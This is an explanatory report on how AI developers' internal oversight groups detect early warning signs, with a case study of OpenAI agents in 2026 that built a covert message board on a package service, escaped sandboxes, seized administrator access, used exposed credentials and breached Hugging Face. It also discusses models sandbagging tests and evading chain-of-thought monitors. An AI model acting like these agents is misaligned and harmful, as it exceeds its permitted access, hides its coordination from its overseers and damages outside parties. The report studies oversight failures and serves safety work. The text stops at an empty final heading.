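# How well internal safety oversight groups detect early warning signs in AI development

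## What is an early warning sign in AI development, and who inside a company should catch it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, employ people to check whether the work is safe. Some sit on board committees and read reports. Others watch models during training, and at OpenAI they can halt one in under a minute. An *oversight group* is any body inside a company whose job is to review or challenge the safety of the company's work. It may be a board committee, an advisory group, a safety team or *internal audit*, which tests whether risk controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines.

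These groups' work depends largely on the company's *safety framework*, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Twelve companies published frameworks after the international AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is not yet entirely clear what would count as a violation, according to the same study.

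Part of an oversight group's job is to notice problems before they cause harm. Judging how often these groups succeed first requires defining the warning signs they should look for.

### Incidents, precursors and near misses

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system or its development causes harm or breaches a boundary the developers meant to hold. A *precursor* is an observable event or condition that makes a later incident more likely or helps cause it. A *near miss* is a precursor that only chance or a last remaining safeguard kept from becoming an incident.

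An episode at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how the terms apply. A model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had built to be isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a human responder started on the alert three minutes later. The breach was an incident despite the quick response. The faulty setting was a precursor, because it existed before the model used it and an engineer checking the configuration could have found it. The episode would have been a near miss if a second barrier further out had refused the connection. The fault and the model's behaviour would have been the same, but the only result would have been a log entry.

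Under this definition, a precursor must raise the chance of an incident, but no incident has to follow. A faulty setting that no model ever exploits therefore counts, and a group that finds and repairs one has caught a precursor even if nothing would have gone wrong without the repair. A precursor must also be observable to someone who looks in the right place, so a hidden tendency in a model counts only once it leaves some trace in tests, logs or written reasoning.

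The labels also depend on which incident is being considered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) escaped a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, more than 30 hours before they breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The escape was an incident because it breached a boundary, but it was also a precursor to the worse incident that followed. Anyone counting detections has to say whether they are counting the escape as an incident or as a precursor.

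### Where a precursor can lie

Developers try to ensure that no single failure is enough to cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. A serious incident therefore usually requires several failures at once: the model is able and disposed to do something its developers do not want, a safeguard has a gap, and the people responsible have missed both. Any of these can persist for a long time without visible harm, so a warning sign can appear in the model, in a technical control or in the organisation.

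Signs in a model's behaviour come from tests and from what the model does and writes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and *chain-of-thought monitoring* automatically reads that reasoning to flag misbehaviour. For example, OpenAI says monitors can more easily catch a model that writes out its intention to cheat than one that omits it. A drop in how much a model reveals is therefore also a warning sign, and OpenAI now evaluates how much models reveal, both during training and before deployment.

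These signs may get harder to read as models improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sorts the risk of losing control of a model into tiers. A model in the lowest tier might subtly underperform on a test when instructed to. One in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects to revise them, but they imply that behavioural evidence becomes weaker at about the point where it matters most.

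A technical control can be defective even when the model behaves well. The September network setting is one example. Others would be a deployment that no monitor covers, or an alert that goes to an inbox nobody reads. Watching the model won't reveal these faults until it exploits one, so somebody has to test the controls themselves.

Warning signs can also come from the organisation itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its safety framework, and the October 2024 entry lists where the company fell short in the framework's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic *elicitation*, the techniques that draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. Still, weak elicitation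 can make a model look less capable than it is, so a company could cross one of its own thresholds without noticing. Organisational problems can also develop slowly through *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide the work of catching warning signs according to a standard scheme called the *three lines model*. It separates the people who run an activity, the people who monitor and challenge them, and internal audit, which checks both groups. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes how an AI company might use the model.

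In his account, the first line is research and product development. The people who create a risk also manage it day to day, and responsibility runs up from project leads to the executives in charge of research or products. The second line gives the first expert advice on risk, and monitors and challenges its work. Both lines belong to management. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of whether the other two are working. The board (called the "governing body" in the model) sits outside the three lines. It delegates to management, oversees internal audit and answers to stakeholders for the result.

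The scheme probably took shape in the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% said their organisation followed it, although that figure excludes anyone who had not heard of it. In 2022 he found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, though the technology companies did seem to have internal audit functions.

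Most of the evidence for the model is that it is widely used. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and he suggests that this is partly because nobody can run a randomised trial on a company's structure. Critics he cites say that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. He thinks these shortcomings are real but not serious enough to reject the model. Whether or not it reduces risk, the model is useful here for describing who does what.

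Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes oversight in terms of lines, so assigning their groups to lines takes some judgement. The researchers and engineers who train a model are clearly first line. A safety team that tests the model and an advisory group that reviews the results belong to the second line, because both challenge the work while remaining part of management. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, also fits there, though its present status is unclear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Board committees are part of the governing body.

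Incident responders are hard to assign to a single line because one team may well do both first-line and second-line work. Running a monitor or shutting down a training run is first-line work because it is operational, while checking other teams' runs for misbehaviour is second-line work.

The third line, internal audit, is the hardest to find in the published documents. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for it, but they scored only what the frameworks contained, and a company may have internal auditors its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and to having an outside firm review roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures. Neither quite amounts to internal audit, because the internal reviews need not come from a function that reports to the board, and the other review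 is external.

### Reviewers and responders

The groups also differ in when they look. Some review planned decisions, such as the release of a model, while others handle live alerts. This difference is separate from the division into three lines, and it determines which precursors a group could see.

A reviewer works from a file containing test results, a description of the safeguards, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A careful reader can tell from this file that a model is close to a dangerous capability, or that a safeguard looks too weak for it. The file is also a summary, and its information is current only up to a certain date. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, the company's periodic Risk Reports cover its models and activities as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

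Incident responders start from an event. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes OpenAI's plan for AI safety incidents, in which reports come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff decide whether an event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the relevant internal teams. Response teams then look for the cause, contain the damage and fix what they can. *Escalation* means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it, and in incident response it may have to happen within minutes.

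The automated part of OpenAI's system first uses probes to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to judge whether a human should step in. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, by the end of October 2026 this covered every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, along with all internal traffic of its coding tool, Codex.

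In November OpenAI added a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software running a model must get approval from Control Room before it returns an answer. Once a person or a monitoring model cancels the task, Control Room refuses approval and the model stops within 35 seconds. The monitoring model therefore shares *stop authority*, the recognised power to halt a training run, an evaluation or a release. If Control Room fails, requests to the frontier research models stop until it recovers.

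Reviewers and responders can miss different warning signs. The September breach happened during a training run, when no release decision was pending, so a committee that meets to approve releases could not have foreseen it from its papers. Responders would not have been alerted to Anthropic's weak elicitation in 2024, because a test that underestimates a model triggers no alert. Some information does pass between the two groups. OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to its risk assessments, and its staff may write a retrospective after an investigation "if needed".

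Planned review has also been moving earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Control Room applies a modest version of the idea by requiring an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 covers review before a model's internal deployment separately from monitoring of its use afterwards.

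### The main bodies in late 2026

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of the company's own leaders, oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" capability must have safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" capability must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The group recommends what safeguards a model needs and judges whether they are sufficient, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. Its role is only advisory, and OpenAI (2025) describes its output as recommendations to leadership.

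These rules are still changing. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI describes the advisory group's part in those reviews loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by a committee of the board.

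That committee is the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 and which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI stated in February 2025 that the committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The statement does not cover training runs. The committee also receives material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* for oversight, as does the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

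Coulton (2025), in a short Bloomberg item titled *OpenAI*, reported that the company also planned to seek outside advice through a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group that would bring in experienced cyber defenders to work with its teams.

Anthropic gives more power to a single official. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, carries out the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, now in version 3.4 (July 2026). The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer together make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the report's assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Among the twelve frameworks that Stelling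 and colleagues read, only Anthropic's described a dedicated risk officer in detail; those of G42, Cohere and Microsoft briefly mentioned something similar.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a Risk Report after the decision. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic set it up in 2023 with the power to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Both bodies must approve the report before the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

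Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and then revised it four times by July. The April revision extended the Trust's role. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council. A review began when a model reached an "alert threshold", a test result suggesting that a dangerous capability might be near. The company then wrote a response plan for one or more of the councils to review and approve. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so these details may have changed.

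Meta and xAI emphasized named committees less in the frameworks they published in 2025. At Meta, a leadership team decided on each frontier release and could approve the model, ask for more testing or demand further safeguards. At xAI, individual staff members called "risk owners" were responsible for reducing particular risks. Either company may have changed its arrangements since then.

| Body | Who appoints it or sits on it | What triggers its review | Advises or decides |
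|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | A model nearing High or Critical capability; possibly each move to a new stage of deployment | Advises; leadership decides |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Major releases; material changes to the governance framework | Oversees; can delay a release |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | A designated member of staff; the policy names no appointing body | Risk Reports; development and deployment decisions; reports of noncompliance | Decides, jointly with the chief executive on Risk Reports |
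| Anthropic: board | The Trust can choose a majority | Approved Risk Reports; proposed policy changes | Usually informed; decides on policy changes and must approve reports that rest on marginal risk |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors | Approved Risk Reports; regular briefings | Usually informed or consulted; must approve reports that rest on marginal risk, and the choice of outside reviewers |
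| Google DeepMind: safety councils (February 2025) | Company staff and executives | A model reaching an alert threshold | Approve the response plan |
| Meta: leadership team (2025) | Company executives | A proposed frontier release | Decides |
| xAI: risk owners (2025) | Company staff | Continuing responsibility for a particular risk | Responsible for reducing the risk |

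## How can detection be measured?

A count of incidents cannot show what an oversight group misses. A company with no recorded incidents may have a group that caught every precursor, but it may also have had few precursors to catch, or several that nobody noticed and that came to nothing. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, argue that people often mistake luck for skill when they judge performance by raw outcomes. They suggest adjusting for the risks taken and asking how a system would cope with conditions it has not yet met. For an oversight group, that means finding out which warning signs it fails to detect.

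### What a clean record can establish

Surgeons faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when some who performed the newly popular endoscopic operations claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule from the Canadian statistician Hanley. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

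If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule's upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this value is close to 3/*n*.

Suppose an AI company has run 100 evaluation campaigns without an incident. Its true incident rate could still be 3% per campaign, since a company with that rate would have no incidents in 100 campaigns about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take 3,000 campaigns without an incident. This is partly why the American nuclear regulator has a programme for studying precursors, which are more common than accidents.

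Even the 3% figure is favorable to the company, because it applies only if the campaigns are comparable and the company would have noticed any incident. A campaign on last year's model is poor evidence about a more capable one. If the company notices only half of its incidents, 100 campaigns with no recorded incidents are compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

However, 3% is an upper bound, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using upper bounds out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to use other knowledge about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. The rule is therefore useful for rebutting claims that a clean record proves safety, but it is a poor way to estimate how often incidents will happen. Using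 other knowledge is sensible, though there may be little available for a new kind of model.

When testing does turn up failures, the developer fixes them and then wants to know how likely the next test session is to reveal a kind nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, from 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If five kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is roughly 0.5%.

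*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for a developer who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good enough. An ordinary confidence bound is not valid in that case, because each extra check is another opportunity to stop on a lucky result. The paper's bound holds no matter when the developer stops, and on records of real coding-agent sessions it was tighter than a simple correction to the older method. The test sessions must resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and someone must be able to recognise failures in at least a sample of them. A developer can therefore use the method to decide when to stop testing, but not to measure how well its reviewers spot failures.

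### Four stages between a precursor and a response

A precursor has to pass through four stages before a company can prevent the incident:

1. **Seen:** a person or a monitor has the evidence in front of them.
2. **Recognised:** someone, or some automated check, identifies it as a sign of danger.
3. **Escalated:** the warning reaches someone with the authority to act.
4. **Acted on in time:** that person does something effective before the incident.

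If a group succeeds 90% of the time at each of four stages, and the stages are independent, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. It misses about a third of the precursors even though no single stage looks bad. A 95% success rate at every stage would raise the total to 81%. If three stages stay at 90% and the fourth falls to 50%, the total is only 36%, so finding the weakest stage matters more than improving the others. Sornette and colleagues describe the same arithmetic in research productivity, where someone who is 50% better at each of ten subtasks ends up almost 58 times as productive.

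Whether failures at different stages are independent matters if the company measures each stage separately, for example by testing its monitors one month and its escalation procedure the next. The overall rate could be as high as 90% if every stage fails on the same obscure precursors, or as low as 60% if each stage fails on different ones. Following individual warnings from start to finish avoids this uncertainty.

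Failures at each stage also leave different amounts of evidence. A decision not to act may appear in meeting minutes, and a warning that nobody escalated may survive in a chat message, but a precursor that nobody saw may leave no record. Investigators are therefore likely to find more failures at the later stages, even if most precursors are missed at the first.

### Recall, lead time and false alarms

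*Recall* is the share of all precursors present that a group detects. It covers the first two stages, so a group that sees 90% of precursors and recognises 90% of those has a recall of 81%. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the precursors that were present.

*Lead time* is the time between the first detection of a precursor and the incident that detection could have prevented. How much is needed depends on the response. The 30 hours between the sandbox escape and the Hugging Face breach would have been ample time to stop a run, but perhaps not enough to convene a board. An average lead time can overstate a group's performance if it includes only the precursors that the group detected. For example, a group that catches one precursor a month early and misses nine has an average lead time of a month if the misses are left out, but only three days if each miss counts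 as zero.

A false alarm is an alert with nothing dangerous behind it. False alarms are a serious problem when the thing a monitor is looking for is rare. Suppose that one training run in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 95% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million runs, the result would be:

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
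| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about one in 106. Better recall barely helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous runs would still produce about 100 false alarms for each real alert. If the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, about one alert in 12 would be real.

This is a good reason to check alerts in layers, as OpenAI does. Suppose a second check also passes 95% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. About 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would then remain, which a human team could plausibly read, but recall would fall from 95% to about 90%. Without such a filter, responders who find nothing behind a hundred alerts in a row may stop reading them carefully and miss real cases that the first monitor flagged.

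### Estimating what two reviews both missed

One reviewer's findings aren't enough to calculate recall, the share of existing problems that the reviewer found. A reviewer who finds thirty problems might have found all of them or only a tenth. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains how a second, independent inspection solves this. The method, *capture–recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them and count how many of them appear in a later catch. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working with AI tools, credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

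Suppose one safety review finds 30 problems, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first review found 12 of the 20 problems on the second list, so its recall is about 60%. The second review found 12 of the 30 problems on the first list, so its recall is about 40%. If the first review's 30 problems are about 60% of the total, the total is about 50. Together the reviews found 38 different problems (30 + 20 − 12), so an estimated 12 remain undetected.

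These numbers are rough because they depend on a small number of shared problems. The estimated total would have been 67 with 9 shared problems and 40 with 15. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, which is more than many companies would assign to the same question.

It can also be hard to tell whether two reviewers have found the same problem, especially if they describe it differently. Gadrich and Katriel show that the number of defects each inspector finds per item can be enough to estimate how many they miss, if both examine many items. Both inspectors tend to find more defects in items that contain more, and the strength of this correlation can be used to estimate each one's miss rate. In their simulations, with a true average of ten defects per item, the estimated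 average had a standard deviation of about 2.5 with 100 items and 1 with 500. A company could perhaps apply this method to logs of training runs, but not to a handful of model releases.

The biggest weakness of this method is that it assumes the reviews are independent. If there were really 100 problems, and half of them lay where neither reviewer looked, the reviews could still produce lists of 30 and 20 with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 50. The first review's recall would appear to be 60% when it was actually 30%. Shared blind spots always make the estimated total too low and recall too high, because they make the overlap larger than it would be if the reviews were independent.

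Statisticians have partial remedies. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), on software testing by large groups of outside workers, describes models that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them. None of these models can count problems that no reviewer could find. Two committees that read the same summary, or two monitors built on the same model, could easily both be unable to find the same problem. Reviewers with different information and methods are more useful, but if they specialise too much, their lists of problems will hardly overlap and the estimate of recall will be too low.

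### Planted problems and replays

A company can plant problems itself so that it knows how many there were to find. In the 1970s, software engineers added known bugs to programs and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real bugs remained. They borrowed the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that used artificial signals to keep radar operators alert. An AI company could plant harmless configuration faults or staged transcripts of misbehaviour.

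If a group finds 16 of 20 planted problems, its measured recall is 80%, though with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. By the rule of three, a group that finds all 60 planted problems could still be missing about 5% of problems like them. The company can also follow each planted problem to see whether anyone escalates it and how long a decision takes.

Testers can plant only the problems they can imagine, and real failures may be subtler. Finding most of the planted problems is therefore limited evidence that a group would find unfamiliar ones, but missing many of them is worrying, because a group that misses faults its colleagues thought of will probably miss others. The test is also much less useful if staff know it is coming.

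In a *replay*, the company runs its current monitors over the stored logs of a real incident to see whether and when they would have raised an alert, as OpenAI did with the activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion. These logs are more realistic than staged problems, but the engineers may have tuned the monitors to that incident. A fair replay would include incidents the engineers did not use for tuning, and ordinary logs to measure false alarms. Even a fair replay cannot show whether a tired responder would have believed the alert.

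### Why good teams may report more errors

Groups that report fewer problems are not necessarily better. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher, on hospital drug errors. She predicted that units with better leadership and working relationships would have fewer errors, but they had more.

Edmondson's study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals over six months. Trained investigators looked for drug errors through daily chart reviews, visits and confidential reports, and detected between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. The rate correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching and at 0.76 with their ratings of the unit's performance. Edmondson's explanation was that people in open units were more willing to report errors, so more came to light.

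Some of the findings support her. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that chart reviews also found. Adverse drug events that involved no human error showed no relationship with the quality of the unit.

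Still, the study covered only eight units, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report also fell short of statistical significance. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected, so the better-led units may have made more mistakes. The study makes a low count of reports hard to interpret, but it doesn't establish that good teams are safer.

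If reports of odd model behaviour double after an AI company hires a new head of safety, the models may have become worse or staff may have become more willing to speak up. Independent searches for the same problems before and after the hire can help distinguish the two. If they find about the same number each time, better reporting is the likelier explanation. Hospitals similarly compare patient charts with incident reports to estimate how much goes unreported.

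### The hindsight objection

Most public evidence about missed warnings comes from investigations after something has gone wrong. An objection to this evidence is that investigators who know the outcome will see warnings that nobody could reasonably have recognised at the time.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested whether being told an outcome makes people judge it more probable. Participants read short descriptions of obscure historical events and clinical cases, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened, while four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told of an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

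Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In a passage about a war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal, one detail was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Participants who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

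FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failed ones. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect. The failures are a reason for caution about how large the bias is and how reliably it appears.

However, the objection doesn't depend entirely on psychology. In the monitoring example, each real alert arrives among about 105 false ones. An investigator who starts from the incident goes straight to the real alert and may wonder how anyone missed it, while the responder had to find it among about 106 alerts. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor partly inspired Fischhoff. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls how she traced the blame that fell on the American naval commander for missing signals buried in noise.

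The objection largely doesn't apply to planted problems, because the company decides what counts as a detection before the test begins. Nor does it apply to capture–recapture if both reviewers finish their lists before any incident. It applies most to recall calculated from an incident investigation, because the investigator decides afterwards which events were precursors. It applies partly to lead time, because the timestamp on an alert is fixed but someone still has to choose which alert counts as the first real warning. A replay has the same problem unless the engineers set the alert threshold in advance.

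Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers a mix of logs from before the incident and logs from uneventful periods, without revealing which are which. The share of pre-incident logs that reviewers flag estimates recall, and the share of uneventful logs they flag is the false-alarm rate. Where this is impossible, the best evidence is what people wrote at the time. A message in which an employee called some behaviour dangerous shows that the employee recognised the danger, which can't be inferred from evidence in a log that nobody read.

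## What warnings preceded the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not discover its part in the break-in until 20 July, but its staff had come across the agents' behaviour three times before it happened, first in late May. The work continued each time, though in July only after a short pause.

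Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), released on 26 August, is the fullest account and includes a dated chronology. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post from the same day, is shorter and in places franker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope. There is therefore very little evidence against which to check OpenAI's account of who at the company saw what.

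### Notes in a package service

The agents worked in sandboxes, and many had no internet access. OpenAI let them download the software packages they needed from Artifactory, a service it ran on its own network that could reach the internet. Many of the agents shared one login, so agents that were supposed to work alone could all write to the same place.

The earliest agent-written file that investigators found on the package service dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the service fetch the documents, leaving a file behind. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note asking other agents to upload it if they found it. The next day, more agents found such notes and began adding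 their own, and the service gradually became a message board. The shared login already let agents write files, so they did not need to hack the service to do this. Also on 13 May, an agent looking for the same protein file tried a Hugging Face credential that somebody had exposed online.

Nothing in OpenAI's two accounts suggests that anyone noticed these precursors at the time. Detection failed at the first of the four stages because, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, no person or monitor looked at the evidence that existed. A note addressed to other agents is stronger evidence of a problem than a stray file, because OpenAI meant to keep agents apart in most of its training. Someone who read the 12 May note the day it was written would have had 60 days to respond before the break-in.

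### What a team saw in late May

By 26 May, agents had found a working route to the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report, "an internal team" observed an agent using the board and saw instances of disallowed internet access.

OpenAI has not said which team this was, how it interpreted the behaviour or whom it told. The board stayed in use through June, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know it existed. The warning therefore passed the first stage but did not reach some of the people who needed it about six weeks later. It is less clear whether the team recognised it as a sign of danger. AI developers often see *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way nobody intended, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has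 observed. Engineers used to such cases could have taken the notes for another fault in a training environment.

Agents in an unrelated training workload went further on the same day. They had some web access through a controlled channel, found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. But it was an unauthorised use of other people's Hugging Face accounts 46 days before the intrusion, so it counts as a separate incident under the definition used here. It isn't clear whether the team that saw the disallowed internet access also saw this.

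Because OpenAI did not act in May, the message board and the internet route were still open while it trained the model that later did most of the hacking. This was one of several research models that OpenAI was training in May and June and did not plan to release. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from a training run that contributed to this model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had increased as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned the model a reward, which makes a behaviour more likely to recur. By July, the problem therefore lay partly in the model, and repairing the package service could not fix that part.

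The same review found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted total cases would probably have missed this increase.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a sweep of network ports, a common way of looking for machines to connect to. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

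Of the signals before the intrusion, this one got furthest through the four stages while staff still understood what the agents were doing. A monitor raised it, and people investigated and found the right cause. It then reached staff whose advice on stopping the run evidently counted, although OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether they had the authority to stop it themselves. The warning failed at the last stage because nobody acted on it.

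OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The responders may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working as intended, since agents told to hack something will do things that look like hacking. However, the agents were instructed to exploit particular flaws in particular target programs, and OpenAI's own package service was not one of those targets. The responders may also have underestimated how much access the agents had gained. The agents had taken administrator control the evening before, and they kept using it for eight days. OpenAI does not mention anyone discovering the takeover until 5 July.

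### The outage and the rebuild

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in the package service. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an administrator-level compromise, including a user account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July. It had no shared login, and the known route to administrator control was closed. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

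As a response to a compromised server, this was quick and fairly thorough, but the server was only part of the problem. OpenAI says that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. These leaders were warned about the broken server, but apparently not about what the agents were doing with it. The rebuild erased the messages on the board, but only as a side effect.

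The repair seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that METR later examined.

### The intrusion

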